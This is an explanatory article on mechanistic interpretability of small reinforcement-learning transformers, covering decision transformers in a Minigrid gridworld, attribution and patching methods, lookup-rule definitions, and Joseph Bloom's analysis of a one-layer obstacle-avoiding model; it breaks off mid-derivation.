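# Mechanistic interpretability of lookup-style decision rules in small reinforcement-learning transformers

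## Small transformers that choose actions, and the tools for examining them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's weights and internal activity, what computation the network performs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the field studies language models. A smaller branch studies transformers, the type of network behind those models, whose output is an action, such as a step through a maze, a swap of two numbers, or a move in a board game.

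These networks are tiny by current standards, sometimes a single layer deep, and their behaviour often looks as if a short table could produce it. One entry in such a table, for example "with a wall ahead, turn right", is a lookup rule. Table-like behaviour is weak evidence that the network contains a table, because a different computation may give the same answers. Even if there is a table, its entries may be spread across the whole network rather than each stored in an identifiable part.

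### Acting in a gridworld

A gridworld is a simulated room made of square tiles. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used library of gridworlds. The example here is the library's Dynamic Obstacles room, which the Farama Foundation's documentation describes as empty except for a green goal square and several moving obstacles. An agent has to reach the goal without a collision.

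The state is everything true of the room at a given moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces and where each obstacle is. The agent receives only an observation, a view of 7 by 7 tiles. Three numbers describe each tile (the kind of object on it, its colour, and whether a door there is open, closed or locked), which makes 147 numbers in all. The agent then takes one of three actions: turn left, turn right or move forward. Papers on the subject often write "state" when they mean the observation.

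A reward is a number the environment returns after an action. An episode is one run from start to finish. Hitting an obstacle gives −1 and ends the episode, and running out of time gives 0. Reaching the goal gives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that gets there in a fifth of the allowed time receives a reward of 0.82. The policy maps what the agent has observed to the probabilities of its actions. A good policy in this room gives "forward" almost no probability when an obstacle is directly ahead. In *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Rahman and colleagues (2023) describe the general aim as maximising the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

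### Learning by trial and error, and learning from recordings

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts for a while with its current policy, and the algorithm then makes several training passes over what happened. A learned value function forecasts future reward at each step, and the algorithm estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better things went than forecast. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

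Several passes over the same small batch can push the policy much too far. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

With ε = 0.2, if an action went well and had probability 0.5, clipping removes any further gain from raising its probability above 0.6. Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

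The decision transformer learns from recorded episodes instead, and never acts during training. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned each episode into a sequence in which three tokens repeat: return-to-go, observation, action. The return-to-go (RTG) at step t is the reward that the rest of the episode brought,

RTG(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T),

where T is the last step. A model that reads the last K steps thus receives 3K tokens. At the position of each observation token it learns to predict the action that the recorded agent took next.

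The recorded agents need not have performed well, because the RTG distinguishes their good episodes from their bad ones. In *Dynamic Obstacles* all reward arrives at the end, so an episode that ended in a collision has an RTG of −1 at every step, while a quick success has a high positive one. The model learns which actions went with which RTG. To run the model, an experimenter sets the RTG for the first step and then subtracts each reward as it arrives. An RTG of 0.9 should produce behaviour like that of successful agents, and −1 should produce behaviour like that of agents heading for a collision. Any rule inside such a model is therefore likely to include the RTG among its conditions, along with what is in view.

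Chen and colleagues illustrated the method with paths through a graph. They trained the model only on random walks, and it produced shortest paths when they requested the highest possible return. This example slightly overstates what the method can do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes difficulty joining good stretches from different episodes as the central limitation of decision transformers.

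The two kinds of training can also be done in sequence. Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, trained a PPO agent on *Dynamic Obstacles*, kept the good and bad episodes it produced during training, and trained a decision transformer on them. *200 COP in MI*, a post from a series on open problems in the field, offers the guess that trial and error leaves "vestigial organs", circuits that were useful early in training but later became obsolete, and that a second network trained to copy the finished agent would lack them.

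### One forward pass

One example is a decision transformer with one layer, two attention heads and a context of one timestep. It reads a return-to-go (RTG) token and an observation token, and predicts the action from the observation token's position.

The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. It multiplies the single RTG number by a learned vector and the 147 observation numbers by a learned matrix. Both results have the same length, say 128, and the network adds a learned vector for the time step to each. The sum at each position starts the residual stream, a running vector to which every later component adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and each component's output remains available to later components unless one of them cancels it.

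An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query vector at the observation's position and a key vector at each position it may read from, which means the observation itself and anything earlier. The dot product of query and key gives each position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. In this small model the head can only divide its weight between the RTG and the observation. It then adds to the residual stream at position i

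Σⱼ A(i, j) · Wₒ Wᵥ xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the attention weight, and Wᵥ and Wₒ are the head's learned value and output matrices.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this expression has two separable parts. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines the weights A, and so which positions the head attends to. The product WₒWᵥ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head outputs from those positions. In a one-layer attention-only network, one can multiply these matrices out and read the result as a table. For language models, the entries link an earlier word, the current word and a possible next word.

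A head's table is restricted, however, because the head stores it as a product of two factors, one for the earlier and current words and one for the earlier and next words. The head therefore cannot set every three-way combination freely. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The same restriction applies to a single head in a gridworld policy.

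The multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention and works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back into the stream. The nonlinearity lets a neuron respond to a conjunction, such as a high RTG together with an obstacle ahead, rather than to each fact separately. It also makes MLPs harder to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis because they had made little progress on them. Finally, the network takes the dot product of the residual stream with a learned vector for each of the three actions. The results are the action logits, which a softmax converts into probabilities.

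### Splitting an action's score among the components

Because every component adds to the residual stream, one can divide the final scores among them. Write e for the embedding at the observation's position, h₁ and h₂ for what the two heads add there, and m for what the MLP adds. The final vector is x = e + h₁ + h₂ + m. If w(a) is the learned vector for action a, its logit is

ℓ(a) = w(a)·x = w(a)·e + w(a)·h₁ + w(a)·h₂ + w(a)·m,

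plus a constant if the output layer has one. Each term is the direct contribution of one component, and the technique goes by the name of direct logit attribution.

Most transformers complicate this with layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the whole vector according to its mean and spread. Each term's contribution then depends on all the others, and the sum is exact only when the scale is fixed at its value from a particular run. Bloom removed layer normalisation from the gridworld model to keep the analysis linear.

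A single logit still has no meaning by itself. Softmax gives action a the probability exp ℓ(a) ÷ Σ exp ℓ(b), where the sum runs over all actions b. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by the same amount, so no probability changes. A head that adds 2 to "forward" may have added 2 to everything. The quantity to look at is the logit difference,

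ℓ(forward) − ℓ(right) = log( p(forward) ÷ p(right) ).

Suppose the embedding contributes +1.4 to this difference, one head −2.0, the other 0 and the MLP −0.5. The total is −1.1, which makes "right" about three times as probable as "forward". The head that contributed −2.0 is the main direct reason. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust logit differences more than probabilities because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

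With three actions, the logit difference between any two leaves out the third. Bloom accepted this because the logits for "left" and "right" moved closely together. A more serious limitation is that direct attribution measures only what a component itself adds to the logit difference. If a head matters because an MLP neuron uses its output, the head's own term may be close to zero and the MLP's term large.

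### Ablation, patching and probing

Direct attribution analyzes a run without changing it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes observational techniques, which show what a network represents, from interventional ones, which show what it uses by changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. Linear probes are observational, while ablation and activation patching are interventional.

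Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and the experimenter sees which behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If an agent with one head ablated runs into obstacles but still turns away from walls, it needed that head to avoid obstacles but not to avoid walls.

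Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The inputs should be nearly identical, such as two observations that differ only in whether an obstacle is directly ahead. If copying an activation from the obstacle run into the clear run makes the agent turn, that activation was sufficient to produce the turn there. If copying an activation from the clear run into the obstacle run makes the agent keep walking, the activation it replaced was necessary for turning. Patching is more selective than ablation because it changes only what differs between the two inputs, but both can mislead when another component compensates for the one being tested.

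A linear probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to predict some fact about the input from the activations h at one layer. It has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and g turns the result into a prediction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea. High accuracy shows that a linear readout can extract the information from h. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to find it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Neither result establishes that the network uses the information. The experimenter also has to choose the fact beforehand, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as inherent to the method, so a probe will miss features that nobody thought to test for.

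### Why researchers study policies this small

If a task is small enough, researchers can check a proposed rule against every case. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train small transformers to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. Six numbers have 720 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so the experimenters could test each agent on all of them, and it is clear which swaps are correct. *Dynamic Obstacles* has too many full observations to inspect one by one, but a proposed rule may depend on only a small part of each. For example, a rule might use only the tile ahead, which is empty or holds a wall, an obstacle or the goal, and an RTG for failing, surviving or succeeding. That gives twelve cases, and in most of them it is clear whether moving forward fits the requested return.

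The OV table of a single head is also much smaller in these models. In the language models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it has about 2.5 billion entries. The corresponding table from 147 observation numbers to three actions has 441 entries, few enough to plot and inspect.

*200 COP in MI* recommends starting with discrete states and actions, tasks that need no memory, and the smallest model that works. It also warns that a network that only memorises a fixed series of steps is too simple to be interesting, and that small models could be harder to interpret if they pack more features into the same few dimensions. Bloom regarded the analysis of the gridworld model, which had one layer and three possible actions, as only weak evidence that the same methods would work on more complicated decision transformers.

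## What counts as a lookup rule

One equation states the claim that a policy follows a lookup rule:

ℓ(a) = T[token, f(state)](a) + c.

Here ℓ(a) is the logit of action a, and c is any amount that is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the softmax output. The token is the instruction, such as an RTG sorted into "fail", "survive" or "succeed". The function f maps the part of the state that the agent observes to one of a few values, such as the kind of object on the tile ahead. T is a small table with a cell for every combination of token and value, and each cell holds a score for each action.

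A trained network is unlikely to satisfy the equation exactly, because its logits vary slightly with details that f leaves out. In practice, the claim is that logits vary much less within a cell than between cells. A weaker version requires only that the same action have the highest logit throughout each cell.

The definition is empty if f gives every state its own value, because any policy is then a table. It is also empty if f returns "the first step of the shortest safe path", because f then does all the planning and a table with three rows fits a perfect planner. So f has to be a condition that one can check from a few parts of the observation, without first working out what to do. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The feature "plays basketball" trivially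 predicts who plays basketball, so they excluded it and counted only features available to the model before it has looked up the answer.

### Measuring a claimed rule

Three numbers describe a claimed rule. The number of cells is the number of token values times the number of values of f, so the gridworld rule about the tile ahead has twelve cells. Coverage is the share of states for which the table has an entry. Agreement is the share of covered states in which the network's preferred action matches the table's, measured only on states not used to build the table.

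None of these measures means much alone. A table with one cell per recorded observation agrees perfectly with the recorded observations but covers no new ones. The one-cell rule "always go forward" covers everything, and it agrees with the agent on 80% of its steps if the agent walks forward that often. Coverage also depends on which states one counts. An agent may face the goal only once in an episode, so a rule about goals covers few steps, even though those steps decide the reward.

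Agreement therefore needs a baseline. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, give an example of how much a baseline can change. They used reinforcement learning to train language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, far larger than a gridworld policy, on the 5,478 legal positions of tic-tac-toe. Their strongest model found a best move in 83.1% of positions with at most two legal moves, and in 63.6% of positions with five or more. Random legal moves would have scored 76.0% and 39.2%. As a share of the possible improvement over chance,

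(score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance),

the model achieved 29.7% on the positions that looked easy and 40.2% on the ones that looked hard. The same correction works for agreement between a rule and a network, with the best one-cell rule in the place of chance.

### What the alternatives predict for new states

Suppose an agent with a high RTG faces an obstacle in a room layout that never appeared in training. If it follows a lookup rule about the tile ahead, it will turn, as it does in every other state in that cell. Moving a different obstacle in the far corner will not change its action.

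An agent that has memorised whole states has no entry for this new state. Its action will depend on how often it took each action in training, or on which stored states resemble the new one, and moving the far obstacle may well change the action.

An agent that searches ahead chooses actions by their consequences. Suppose two states both have an empty tile ahead, but beyond it one has open floor and the other has a dead end. A rule based only on the tile ahead gives the same action in both states, but a search deep enough to reach the dead end can tell them apart. Researchers have looked for this kind of search in chess networks, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites 2024 evidence from Jenner and colleagues of learned look-ahead in one of them.

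Comparisons are harder to distinguish from tables. Suppose an agent sorts the numbers 1 to 8 by swapping two neighbours whenever the left one is larger. There are 56 ordered pairs of different numbers, so a table with 56 cells can produce exactly the same behaviour. The comparison and the table behave differently only if training left out some pair, such as 7 followed by 3. The comparison still gives the right answer for that pair, but the table's cell is empty. Holding out new states from familiar cells therefore tests whether f is right, while testing whether the network has a table at all requires holding out entire cells. Even then, a correct answer in an empty cell shows only that the network generalises somehow.

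*Fact Finding* and similar work treat memorising and generalising as opposites, but a lookup rule does some of each, since it generalises across the inputs within a cell but memorises each cell's output separately. *200 COP in MI* raises the related question of how far trained agents model their environment and how far they are a bundle of learned heuristics. A "bag of heuristics", the phrase used for some Othello models, would be many small lookup tables added together.

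Writing each candidate explanation as a predictor helps show which one a network resembles. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compared the output of transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes with that of four ideal predictors. The predictors either memorised the training processes or generalised beyond them, and used either single-symbol or pairwise statistics. The networks learned in distinct stages, and their loss levelled off near that of one predictor or another. When the training set contained enough different processes, the networks skipped memorisation and moved sharply to the generalising predictor that uses pairwise statistics.

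Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe experiments show how held-out tests can rule out two simple accounts: that a model memorised boards, or that it uses a rule whose f treats rotated and reflected copies of a board as the same state. They split the positions into training and test sets in two ways, once at random and once with all eight rotations and reflections of each board kept in the same set. The strongest model's accuracy was 74% with the random split and 71% with the symmetric one, so it cannot have relied much on recalling rotated or reflected copies of test boards. Nagar and Tan also checked whether the models chose corresponding moves on such copies. They did so 56.7% of the time on groups of boards from training and 57.7% on groups they had never seen. Memorisation should have produced a higher figure for the training groups. The symmetric rule should have produced a figure near 100% for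 both, although boards with several equally good moves would lower it somewhat.

A familiar position in a new format also counts as a new state. When Nagar and Tan drew the boards with text characters instead of describing them in words, accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. The positions were the same, so the f that the model computes depends partly on the format.

### A table that no sum can reproduce

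In the simplest network, the RTG and the object ahead would contribute separately to each action's score. Such a network cannot implement some ordinary tables. For example, at a high RTG, Bloom's trained gridworld model walks forward into the goal but not into an obstacle. At an RTG of −1, it does the reverse.

Let D(R, o) be the logit of "forward" minus the logit of "right" when the RTG is R and the object ahead is o. The agent needs

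D(high, goal) > 0,
D(−1, obstacle) > 0,
D(high, obstacle) < 0,
D(−1, goal) < 0.

Suppose that D(R, o) = g(R) + h(o) for some functions g and h. Adding the two inequalities with "> 0" gives

g(high) + h(goal) + g(−1) + h(obstacle) > 0.

Adding the two with "< 0" gives

g(high) + h(obstacle) + g(−1) + h(goal) < 0.

The left-hand sides contain the same four terms, so they have the same total. That total would have to be both positive and negative, so no such g and h exist.

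An additive policy ranks the objects in the same order at every RTG, because g(R) raises or lowers D by the same amount for every object. It can still avoid more objects at one RTG than at another. This lets it produce the right behaviour both at an RTG of 0, where the agent should survive without finishing and so must avoid both goal and obstacle, and at a high RTG, where it should avoid only the obstacle. It fails at an RTG of −1, where the order has to reverse.

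The proof has a loophole when there are three actions, because it assumes that "right" is the alternative to "forward" in both cases of avoidance. Fix the logit of "forward" at 0 and let the other two be sums of an RTG term and an object term:

| RTG and object ahead | "right" | "left" | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, goal | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | forward |
| high, obstacle | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | right |
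| −1, goal | −2 − 1 = −3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | left |
| −1, obstacle | −2 + 1 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | forward |

This agent turns right to avoid obstacles and left to avoid the goal, which requires no interaction. In Bloom's model, the logits for "left" and "right" moved closely together, so this exception is unlikely there. Applying the proof to another agent requires checking which way that agent turns.

With the loophole closed, the network needs an interaction, meaning a component whose response to the RTG depends on the object. Attention that depends on the state can supply one, but the direct path from the embeddings to the logits and heads with fixed attention weights cannot, because they only add up separate contributions. Suppose one head attends to the RTG token only when the goal is ahead and adds R to D, while another attends to it only when an obstacle is ahead and adds −R. At an RTG of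 0.9, the heads contribute +0.9 in front of the goal and −0.9 in front of an obstacle. At an RTG of −1, they contribute −1 and +1, as required.

An MLP can do it with two neurons, provided a head has first copied the RTG to the observation's position. Let r be 1 for a high RTG and 0 for an RTG of −1, and let q be 1 for a goal and 0 for an obstacle. Then

D = −1 + 2·max(0, r + q − 1) + 2·max(0, 1 − r − q)

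equals +1 when r and q match and −1 when they differ. One neuron is active only for a high RTG with a goal ahead, and the other only for an RTG of −1 with an obstacle ahead.

### Skip-trigrams and their errors

Some attention heads in language models work in much the same way. Elhage and colleagues described one-layer transformers without MLPs as a combination of two kinds of table. One links the current word directly to the next. The other contains skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier word A and the current word B together make C more likely. For example, one head had learned to follow "Israel … K" with "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament. In a gridworld policy with one timestep of context, A is the RTG, B is the observation and C is the action.

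"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that many of the skip-trigrams it found were a form of copying, in which the predicted word C repeats the earlier word A. By its measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. A policy that reads only an RTG and an observation has no action to copy, so its heads must store other kinds of associations.

A head splits its table of skip-trigrams between its QK and OV circuits, which causes errors like the unwanted "keep … in bay". In the gridworld, the OV circuit determines whether a given RTG pushes towards "forward" or "right", and the object ahead can change only how strong that push is. A head that has learned to push forward at a high RTG when the goal is ahead will also push forward when an obstacle is ahead, if it still attends to the RTG at all. Another component then has to cancel the push. A single head's table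 may therefore contain a rule that the policy as a whole does not follow.

The same restriction explains why the construction above used two heads. If a head's attention depends only on the object, raising the RTG moves D in the same direction for both objects, because attention weights are never negative. But D has to rise with the RTG in front of the goal and fall with it in front of an obstacle. A single head can do both only if its attention also depends on the RTG.

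As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, softmax also makes the effect of any skip-trigram depend on what else is in the context, because attending more to one token means attending less to the others. This can make a head more powerful than its table suggests. Suppose a model reads A or B, then C or D, and must answer "yes" to AC and BD and "no" to AD and BC. By the proof above, no sum of separate effects from the earlier tokens gives the right answers. Two heads can give them if the tokens compete for each head's attention. The first head attends to B whenever B is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second token and writes "yes" for C and "no" for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B and the answers swapped. The table entries for C would then show "yes" for one head and "no" for the other, and a reader could not tell which applies without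 knowing which tokens each head attends to most. Reading a table off the weights is safest when few tokens compete for attention, as in a policy whose input is only one RTG and one observation.

With a second layer, heads can use the output of first-layer heads to decide where to attend. Elhage and colleagues compared two-layer models to programs that run an algorithm, whereas they described one-layer models as lookup tables.

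### MLPs as key-value stores

The two-neuron solution above already looks like a table, with each neuron detecting one combination and pushing the score in a fixed direction. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the MLPs of language models in this way. Without the constant terms, such a layer computes

FF(x) = φ(x·Kᵀ)·V,

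where φ is the nonlinearity. Each row of K is a key, which the layer compares with the input x, and the matching row of V is a value, which it adds to the output in proportion to the match.

They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and a graduate student in the field looked for patterns. The student found at least one pattern for every key, such as text ending in the word "substitutes" or text about television shows, and an average of 3.6 per key. This somewhat weakens the idea that each neuron holds one entry. The test also covered only the strongest activations, so it doesn't show what a neuron does at other times.

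The values fit the lookup description less well than the keys did. In the upper layers, the word that a value promoted most matched the actual next word in its key's top example only up to 3.5% of the time, though this is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. The layer adds their values together, and in at least 68% of cases its top prediction differed from that of every single pair in it.

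Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, used newer benchmarks to compare a transformer's own key-value pairs with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The key-value pairs scored about as well as the autoencoder's features. On a test of how well a few features can detect a concept, the pairs in a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 0.827 and the autoencoder scored 0.846. However, a transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that either method has found something the network learned.

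Theory also gives a reason to expect spread-out entries. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that an MLP stores a set of facts if, for every key, its output matches the right value better than any other value. They constructed MLPs in which every fact contributes to the same output weights, so looking up one fact returns its value plus some interference from all the others. These MLPs store a number of facts proportional to W ÷ log W, where W is the number of weights, and no design can improve on that rate. MLPs that give each fact its own neuron store fewer facts.

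The efficiency argument is weak for a table with a dozen cells, since even a small MLP has neurons to spare. It shows that one neuron per cell is not the only solution, but a small network may still use that solution. The margin, which Garcia and colleagues define as the smallest gap between the score of the right value and the score of a competing value, is more useful for small policies. An MLP that stored every fact correctly still failed inside a transformer until this margin was well above zero, because attention passed it slightly noisy keys. Likewise, a policy can agree with a table in every tested state while its logit difference in one cell is close to zero. A small change in some tile that f ignores might then reverse the action.

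### Whether a memorised table has anything to interpret

Nanda and colleagues gave a reason to think some lookups have no further explanation. They studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B retrieves whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. They traced the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not work out how those layers performed it.

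Their explanation for the failure distinguishes two kinds of feature. A microfeature picks out a single example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature covers many examples, such as "first name is George". In pure memorisation, knowing some of the answers helps with the others only by showing which answers are common. So no macrofeature of the input can help find the answer, because it would then help with new examples too. Each intermediate value the network computes must therefore be either an irrelevant macrofeature or an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures. For example, a neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on. Listing the outputs this way describes any neuron exactly, but the list is just another table. On this view, the only full explanation of the lookup is a list of its entries.

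The experiments are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Nanda and colleagues also trained one- and two-layer MLPs to map pairs of integers to random labels, and found these no easier to interpret. The argument also doesn't rule out a readable implementation, such as a network with one neuron for each athlete. Nanda and colleagues thought this too inefficient for training to favour, which is plausible for a language model with a great many facts to store, but much less so when there are only twelve cells.

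For a lookup rule in a small policy, the argument in *Fact Finding* applies differently to f and to T. The value of f is a relevant macrofeature. For example, "obstacle ahead" is true of many states and helps decide the action in all of them, including new ones. The argument therefore gives grounds for optimism about f, because the network has at least something meaningful to represent between input and output.

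The network may not represent f separately, and it may not use a feature that it does represent. In the tic-tac-toe models, a natural f would be the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block. Linear probes on a middle layer of the strongest model identified this only moderately well, scoring 0.69 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and training did not change the score. Yet training raised the rate at which models found a best move from at most 8%, even when they were made to answer in the right format, to between 27% and 76%. Better access to the strategic situation at that layer therefore does not seem to explain the improvement. The probes also distinguished boards that cannot occur in a real game from legal ones, perfectly and at every layer, but the models still chose moves on the illegal boards as usual.

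Most of T's entries in the gridworld follow from whether stepping forward would bring the requested return. If the entries were arbitrary, Nanda and colleagues' conclusion would hold, and one could only list them. T has just twelve cells, so that list would fit on half a page, whereas the one for the athletes has 1,500 entries. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point about their one-layer models, which they felt they understood in the way one understands a large database, with no mystery about how it works but too much in it to keep in mind.

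Many real tasks lie between the extremes. Most English nouns add an "s" in the plural, but a learner has to memorise "children" separately. A policy may follow a twelve-cell table in 95% of states and depart from it in the rest. Some of those departures may follow another rule that nobody has thought of yet. Others may be memorised exceptions, to which the argument from *Fact Finding* fully applies.

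## A one-layer model that avoids obstacles in a gridworld

Joseph Bloom built and analysed the gridworld decision transformer in 2023 as a final project for ARENA, a training programme for AI alignment engineers. Paul Colognese suggested the idea and wrote the first description of the project, and Bloom trained the models and wrote the post that reports the results. Bloom's main claim is that the model appears to learn "trigrams", lookup rules in which an RTG and a fact f(state) together lead to an action. These facts include whether the object directly ahead is the goal, an obstacle or a wall. Bloom also claims that some of these rules are located in particular attention heads.

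### The room, the recordings and the model

In Bloom's description of *Dynamic Obstacles*, the episode ends with a reward of −1 if the agent walks into a wall or an obstacle. The obstacles move at random on every step, whatever the agent does. The room is always the same size and the goal is always in the same corner, which makes several of the results harder to interpret.

The training episodes came from a PPO agent that was still learning. Bloom would have preferred to sample from agents of chosen quality, but storing whatever PPO produced was much quicker. An episode that reached 300 steps ended with a reward of 0, though a quirk in the recording cut a few episodes short. The recordings contain returns of −1, 0 and a range of positive values, with far more near 0.8 than near 0.3. Returns near 0.3 are rarer because, by the reward formula, a return of 0.3 means the agent took 78% of the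 allowed time to reach the goal, and an agent that can find the goal seldom takes that long.

Bloom trained decision transformers with zero, one or two layers, widths of 32, 64 or 128, two or four heads, and contexts of one, three or nine timesteps. The model that performed most reliably at high requested returns had one layer, a width of 128, two heads and a context of one timestep. A longer context would have helped little in this room, because the obstacles move randomly and their past positions don't help predict their next moves. An example command in Bloom's documentation uses 256 MLP neurons and 5,000 training epochs, though the model in the post may have had slightly different settings.

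Bloom removed both layer normalisation and the tanh functions that the original decision transformer applied to its embeddings. The only nonlinear steps left between the input and the logits were the softmax in each attention head and the activation function in the MLP.

### What the model does at three requested returns

To check that the model could imitate bad agents as well as good ones, Bloom ran 500 simulated episodes at each of a range of RTGs and plotted the return achieved against the return requested. A perfect imitator would produce a straight line. This model produced an S-shaped curve that was accurate near −1, 0 and 1, where the agent reliably failed, survived to the end of the episode, and reached the goal, respectively. When the requested return was 0.3, the agent tended to achieve a return closer to 0.8.

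Bloom discounted the model's errors between −1 and 0 because no training episode had a return in that range. A low positive return requires the agent to arrive late by a particular amount, which is hard when obstacles can block the way. One commenter objected that random delays should average out, so the model could still get the timing right on average. Bloom replied that there were few training examples, and that arriving at the wrong time probably adds very little to the training loss compared with crashing when the RTG indicates success. The model may therefore have devoted little capacity to timing. The S-shape fits a claim about lookup rules because the RTG works more like a switch with three positions than like a dial.

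Bloom summarised the model's behaviour in nine cells. The highest RTG among them is 0.90, because the time penalty makes a return of 1 impossible.

| Object directly ahead | RTG −1 | RTG 0 | RTG 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| Obstacle | does not avoid | avoids | avoids |
| Goal | avoids | avoids | does not avoid |

The wall row is the same at every RTG. The model turns away from walls even at an RTG of −1, when it is supposed to fail and could do so by walking into one. The obstacle and goal rows change in opposite directions as the RTG rises, so the effect of the RTG depends on the object ahead.

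Another reader asked whether the model at −1 is simply the model at 1 with a constant bias towards turning left. Bloom answered that the two behave in characteristically different ways. The obstacle row supports this, because a bias towards turning could keep the agent from reaching the goal but could not make it walk into obstacles.

It is less certain how closely the model follows the nine cells. They describe what an agent has to do to achieve the three returns, and Bloom studied the model by playing the game with a live display of its preferences. The post doesn't report how often the model agrees with the cells over a large sample of states. There may also be an exception. In discussing one of the ablations, Bloom writes that the model does not walk into obstacles at RTGs above about 0.2 to 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the "avoids" entry at an RTG of 0.

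The table does not capture some of the model's habits, such as a tendency to go round the room clockwise, which Bloom did not fully understand. In the comments, Bloom suggested that the PPO agent had early success with clockwise routes, so training reinforced them and they came to dominate the recordings.

### Three quarters of a goal

Minigrid represents each tile as three numbers, one each for the object, colour and door channels. In the object channel, empty floor is 1, a wall 2, an obstacle 6 and the goal 8. In the colour channel, empty floor is 0, the green goal 1, a blue obstacle 2 and a grey wall 5. Bloom fed these numbers directly into the linear embedding. Because this room has no doors, weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) shrank the door channel's weights to about 10⁻³⁸.

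Let u be the learned vector for the object number of the tile directly ahead, and v the one for its colour number. The tile then adds one of four vectors to the residual stream:

empty floor: u
wall: 2u + 5v
obstacle: 6u + 2v
goal: 8u + v

In the object channel, an obstacle therefore contributes exactly three quarters of what the goal contributes, in all 128 dimensions. This ratio is an accident of how the objects are numbered. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives each kind of object its own input, set to 1 when the object is present and 0 otherwise, and therefore its own independent vector. Bloom had left this out to keep the analysis simple, noticed the consequences only well into the work, and described them as "really dumb".

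To see how the tile ahead directly affects the action, Bloom took the dot product of each vector with the forward-minus-right direction, getting 0.27 for u and −0.742 for v. Multiplying these values by the object and colour numbers gives the tile's contribution to the logit difference.

| Tile ahead | Object part | Colour part | Forward minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | 0.27 × 1 | −0.742 × 0 | 0.27 |
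| Wall | 0.27 × 2 | −0.742 × 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 0.27 × 6 | −0.742 × 2 | 0.136 |
| Goal | 0.27 × 8 | −0.742 × 1 | 1.42 |

Replacing empty floor with a wall lowers the logit difference by 3.44, which divides the odds of "forward" against "right" by about 31. Replacing it with the goal raises the difference by 1.15, which roughly triples the odds. Replacing it with an obstacle lowers the difference by 0.13, which hardly changes them. The direct path from the tile ahead to the action therefore responds strongly to walls and weakly to the goal, and it barely distinguishes an obstacle from empty floor.

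Bloom blames the numbering for the fact that the model avoids walls so much more strongly than obstacles, and some algebra supports this. Write a and b for the two weights. If the direct path is to favour the goal over empty floor, and empty floor over an obstacle, then

7a + b > 0 and 5a + 2b < 0.

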